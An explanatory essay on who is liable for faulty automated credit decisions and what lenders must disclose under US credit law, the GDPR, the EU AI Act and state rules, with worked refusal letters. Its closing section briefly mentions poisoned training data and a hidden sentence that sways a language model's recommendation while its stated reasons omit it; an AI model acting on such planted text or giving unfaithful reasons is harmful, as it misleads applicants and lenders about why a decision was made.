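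Both positions have some merit. If the lender pays the applicant, it can try to recover the money from the bureau, and it has far better access to the bureau than she does. This arrangement works less well if the bureau is large, the lender is small and the contract excludes the bureau's liability. The lender would then pay for a fault it could neither see nor prevent, and the bureau would have little reason to fix its code.

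Inspection is still necessary under strict liability, because a refused loan, unlike an exploding boiler, doesn't by itself prove that anything went wrong. Someone has to rerun the decision to find out whether the applicant should have been approved. The *Mobley* case may depend on an earlier question, whether the software processed an application at all.

Victims also have to know that they have a claim. Suppose a fault makes a lender wrongly refuse 100 applicants a month, each of whom loses $1,000, and 5 of them find out and claim. The lender pays $5,000 a month for $100,000 of harm, so it won't spend $20,000 a month on a check that would prevent all of it. The check would save the lender money only if each claim cost it more than $4,000. In a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, experts suggest that there have been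 few lawsuits over AI screening in hiring because many applicants don't know that employers use it. Regular audits would find such faults even if no victim noticed them.

Compensation can only partly replace individual investigation, as the Horizon schemes show. They offer some claimants a fixed sum, which avoids working out each person's losses. But officials told some people there wasn't enough evidence for a fixed payment, and others believe the fixed sum undervalued their claims. The government has had to create an independent review for each group.

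Unlike strict liability, a reversed burden of proof would let the lender win, but only if it could show that its decision was sound. A missing log would therefore hurt the lender instead of the applicant. The lender would have good reason to store every input and to insist that its suppliers keep old versions of the model. Inspection would still take place, but the lender, which holds the records, would have to pay for it. An outsider would have to check the results, since the lender could otherwise replay the decision with a version of the model that favored its case. A careful lender might still lose because its provider had deleted the version used for the decision.

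The refused applicant is probably best served if the lender answers to her first and argues with its suppliers afterwards. The lender chose the model and the bureau, made the decision, and is the only company in the chain that she knows she dealt with. If it has kept the input, the output and the model version, it can show the bureau that 36 should have been 48 and that she was refused because of the error. But she can't dispute the 36 until she finds out that the lender used it.

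## What must be disclosed to someone who challenges a decision?

The refused applicant can dispute the 36 months only if someone shows her that number. Whether the lender must show it depends on where she lives and which law she relies on. Courts and regulators can usually see much more than she can, but they seldom look at a single refusal unless somebody complains. She has to decide whether to complain based on what the lender gave her.

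### What a US lender has to put in the letter

In the United States, the main duty to disclose comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that her score was too low. The rule has no exception for complicated models, so a lender can't lawfully refuse people using a model if it can't identify the reasons for the refusals.

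The reasons can still be very short. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, described at the start, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how it affected the decision. The lender could presumably also give "time since last missed payment" without disclosing that the number it used was 36.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the refusal was based on a credit bureau's report. The lender must then name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors in it. This helps with most wrong records, but not if the file contains the right date and the bureau's software miscounted the months, as in the Equifax case.

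The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation, which guidance can only explain.

### When a score counts as the decision

A US lender's letter must also state that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it. European Union law can treat the bureau very differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

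A credit bureau might try to avoid these requirements by saying that it only calculates a score and the bank decides, as the German bureau SCHUFA did in the case that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it said were trade secrets.

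The Court rejected SCHUFA's position. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was fully automated. It also affected the woman significantly, since the German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. If a bank relies this heavily on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

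The Court's practical argument is stronger than its reading of the word "decision". If the bank alone counted as making the decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score. The applicant would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

The ruling's implications are less clear for the lender in the running example, which calculates the 572 itself and has an employee who can overrule it. The lender knows its own formula, so the information needed to explain a decision would not be split between two companies. But if the employee follows the score almost every time, the score determines the outcome, as SCHUFA's did. A court would probably want to know how often she disagrees with the score and what she considers before doing so.

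### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what a company has to tell people about its automated assessments of them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract of €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet sued, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

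It had sent her only a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. The score also made no sense, because it showed very good credit standing, while the phone company had refused her for poor credit.

An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but CK still got no explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had disclosed nothing new since losing. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

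The answer was that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. A general remark about equal weighting is not enough, because it can't explain why someone with very good credit was refused. If Dun & Bradstreet had made a different profile of her for the phone company, it had to show her that profile and explain how it was produced.

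A company must provide more than a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't use either to challenge the decision. It also can't avoid explaining a decision by saying that the process is complicated. The points model is so simple that a table of its points might be a fair explanation by itself. The same kind of table for a model with 300 factors would satisfy a demand for openness but wouldn't help the applicant understand the decision.

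The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the running example, the lender could say that she would have passed with 44 months since her last missed payment, or with a debt share of 26%. This is easy to understand, but the lender can choose which changes to mention. It could just as truthfully say that she would have passed with five years at her address instead of three, which would give her no reason to check her payment record.

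The judgment did not settle CK's own case. As the Court points out in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court. More than five years had already passed since CK won in Austria.

### What a judge may see and the applicant may not

An explanation can be clear but false, so the Vienna court also wanted to know how CK could check it. The court's expert said she needed at least the data about her that was used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

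Other people's scores may seem irrelevant to her case, but one score fits many formulas. Suppose the lender secretly gives 8 points for each year at the same address instead of 4, and takes off 12 points for the applicant's postcode. Her score would be

500 + (2 × 42) − (2 × 30) + (1 × 36) + (8 × 3) − 12 = 572,

exactly as under the formula that the lender disclosed. She could redo the disclosed sum, get the right answer and never learn about the postcode. Someone with the same four numbers and a different postcode would score 584, and comparing the two would expose the secret rule.

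Such a list contains other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that objects to disclosure on either ground must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a general exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

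CK might therefore receive a few plain sentences while a judge compares them with the formula and a year of scores. This protects secrets without letting the company decide what counts as a secret. But the judge will usually need an expert, as the Vienna court did, and CK has to rely on their conclusion. The Court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum owed to everyone.

People have a separate right to see the data about them and check that the data are correct, whether or not the decision was automated. The Court indicated that this right extends to data a company generates about a person, such as a credit profile. In the running example, using this right would probably be the quickest way to find the 36.

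### The EU AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Most of its duties require the provider, which develops the system, to inform the deployer and the regulators, rather than giving the applicant information directly.

| Duty | What it means for the loan | Applies from |
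|---|---|---|
| Data quality (Article 10) | The provider uses training data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and examines them for bias | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records its operation automatically, and the provider and the lender generally keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The provider tells the lender how accurate the system is, what its known limits are and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 |
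| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | A competent employee understands the system's limits, including the risk of automation bias, and can overrule it | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The lender explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to a refused applicant who asks | 2 August 2026, on the most literal reading |

The first four duties were also due in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the uses that moved to December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

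The right to an explanation under Article 86 seems to follow a different timetable. The amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it should have applied since August 2026. Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, which predates the amendment, gives the same date.

But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 when they postponed so many other provisions. The applicant's reading is closer to the text, but it isn't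 certain to win.

The right is broader than the one in the GDPR. Agent Liability EU notes that it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if a human takes part. An employee's involvement therefore wouldn't exempt the lender.

The Act also largely exempts older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the high-risk duties begin, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. In 2029, a lender could still buy a scoring system whose training data never had to meet the Act's standard. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to improve an old design, because a significant change would bring all the duties into force.

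One change in the amendment makes bias easier to find by allowing deployers, as well as developers, to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the US, researchers studying lenders often have to guess borrowers' race from their names, as the study of personal loans showed. The new provision doesn't require deployers to look for bias, though.

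### Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, and states that have tried to create one have moved cautiously. Colorado, the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, replaced it before it took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader, called the effort "pretty aggressive".

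Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement drops this duty and instead requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The deployer's duties include notice before use, a plain-language explanation, correction of wrong data, meaningful human review and three years of records, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

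The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. The state's attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules clarifying the disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Companies may therefore have little time to adapt their letters. Explanations are also a poor substitute for the duty that Colorado dropped, because a letter to one applicant can't show that the lender refuses her group more often than others.

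California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, and people have a right to ask about its logic and the outcome and, in some cases, to opt out. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. California's privacy law also exempts much of the financial data that federal privacy law covers, so a job applicant will probably gain more from these rules than a loan applicant.

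How much the involvement of the lender's employee matters therefore depends on the law. US credit law requires reasons for every refusal, whether a person or a system made it. Colorado's rules apply if the score materially influences the decision. California's rules would not apply if the employee did a careful review, and the GDPR's might not either.

### The Houston teachers and the score nobody could reproduce

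The US Constitution guarantees due process, a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. This guarantee binds public bodies, not private lenders. For someone challenging a public body's decision, it can achieve more than a right to an explanation.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, teachers challenged the district's use of scores from the software company SAS in dismissal decisions. The scores estimated how much each teacher had contributed to their pupils' test results. SAS kept the source code secret, and the district didn't check the scores itself. The teachers' expert got limited access under a confidentiality order and couldn't reproduce the scores.

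Mistakes in scores were also hard to correct. The district had told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

In 2017 a federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He didn't order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a public agency bases high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm in a way that violates due process, the remedy is to end the policy while keeping the algorithm secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them.

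This approach puts more pressure on a deployer than the one in the Vienna case. A European judge can look at the secret formula and decide that a short summary is enough for the applicant. In Houston, the district had to choose between secrecy and using the scores for dismissals. But the Houston case ended without a trial, and a trial court's opinion doesn't bind other courts.

Even a score that everyone can reproduce may be a bad measure of teaching. The judge rejected a separate claim that the program was too irrational for the district to use, because the legal standard for rationality is easy to meet. Due process gave the teachers a chance to check the calculation but not to replace the formula with a better one.

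### Who can see what

| Law | The applicant | A court | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The main reasons, any credit score used, the bureau's name and her file there | Records that the parties obtain during the lawsuit, sometimes under a confidentiality order | The lender's records, if the regulator has power to examine it |
| GDPR | Her own data and, for an automated decision, an intelligible account of how the company used them | Also the alleged trade secrets and other people's data, if the company objects to disclosing them | All the personal data and other information it needs for its work |
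| AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Evidence under the country's ordinary rules | Documentation, logs and training data, and the source code if other checks are not enough |

Regulators have the widest access, but different regulators can inspect different systems. The 2026 amendment gives the EU's AI Office power to enter business premises, question staff and order companies to keep data. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that developed the model, such as a model developer's own recruiting assistant. They generally don't cover a bank's credit model, which the national financial supervisor continues to oversee.

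Courts and regulators can also examine only the records that still exist. US lenders must keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months, but she has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so she could sue after the lender has deleted the records needed to check her claim. The AI Act sets a shorter minimum of six months for logs, although other laws often require banks to keep records for longer.

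### Two versions of the refusal letter

This version would probably fail in both the United States and the European Union:

> We have carefully assessed your application using our automated scoring system. Unfortunately, your score did not meet our internal lending standards.

Both statements are insufficient under Regulation B because neither a low score nor a failure to meet internal standards is a specific reason. The letter would also fail as an explanation under the GDPR because it doesn't identify any of her data or describe how the lender used them.

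This version would do better:

> You scored 572 and needed 580. You lost most points on the time since your last missed payment, which the credit bureau reported as 36 months, and on your 3 years at your current address. You would have reached 580 with either 44 months since your last missed payment or a debt share of 26% instead of 30%, if everything else had stayed the same.

US law doesn't require most of these numbers, but they make the letter far more useful. The applicant knows she last missed a payment 48 months ago, so she can see that the letter's figure of 36 is wrong and that the correct figure would have got her the loan. The lender would also benefit by learning of an error that made it turn away a good customer.

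### Faults that even the better letter hides

The better letter works because the wrong number was about her own life, so she could recognize the error. She would have been much less likely to notice it if the lender's model had used a finished score from the bureau. The letter might then truthfully give that three-digit score as the main reason, but she couldn't tell from it that the software had used the wrong date.

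She would also miss poisoned training data. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that false defaults by high earners had lowered the points for income enough to cost her the loan. The better letter wouldn't mention income, because she got 84 points for it and the comparison group averaged 80, so she hadn't fallen behind on it. The lender would have given her accurate reasons for the poisoned model's decision but left out the factor that the attacker had distorted.

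She also would not learn from the letter that the provider had replaced the version the lender tested, even if the tested version would have approved her. The letter explains only the version that ran, and everything in it would be correct, including the statement that a debt share of 26% would have been enough.

If a hidden sentence in a document influenced a language model's recommendation, the reasons the model writes may not mention it, since such explanations are not always faithful. A lender might copy those reasons into the letter in good faith, but they would still be the wrong reasons under both US law and the GDPR.

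Bias against a group is hidden from an applicant because she sees only her own decision. Recent movers could each receive a letter that correctly gives length of residence as the reason for refusal, and none of them would know how often the lender refuses movers who would have repaid. Regulators can look for this bias by comparing thousands of decisions.

Faults in the display are easier to catch if the letter includes the score. Suppose an applicant scored 592, but the employee refused him because her screen still showed the previous applicant's score of 572. If the lender's software takes the figures for the letter from the model's log, he will read that he scored 592, needed 580 and didn't get the loan. CK could point to a similar contradiction because Dun & Bradstreet had told her that her credit was very good. If the software takes the figures from the screen instead, the letter will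 repeat the mistake, and he will have to notice that the income in it isn't his.
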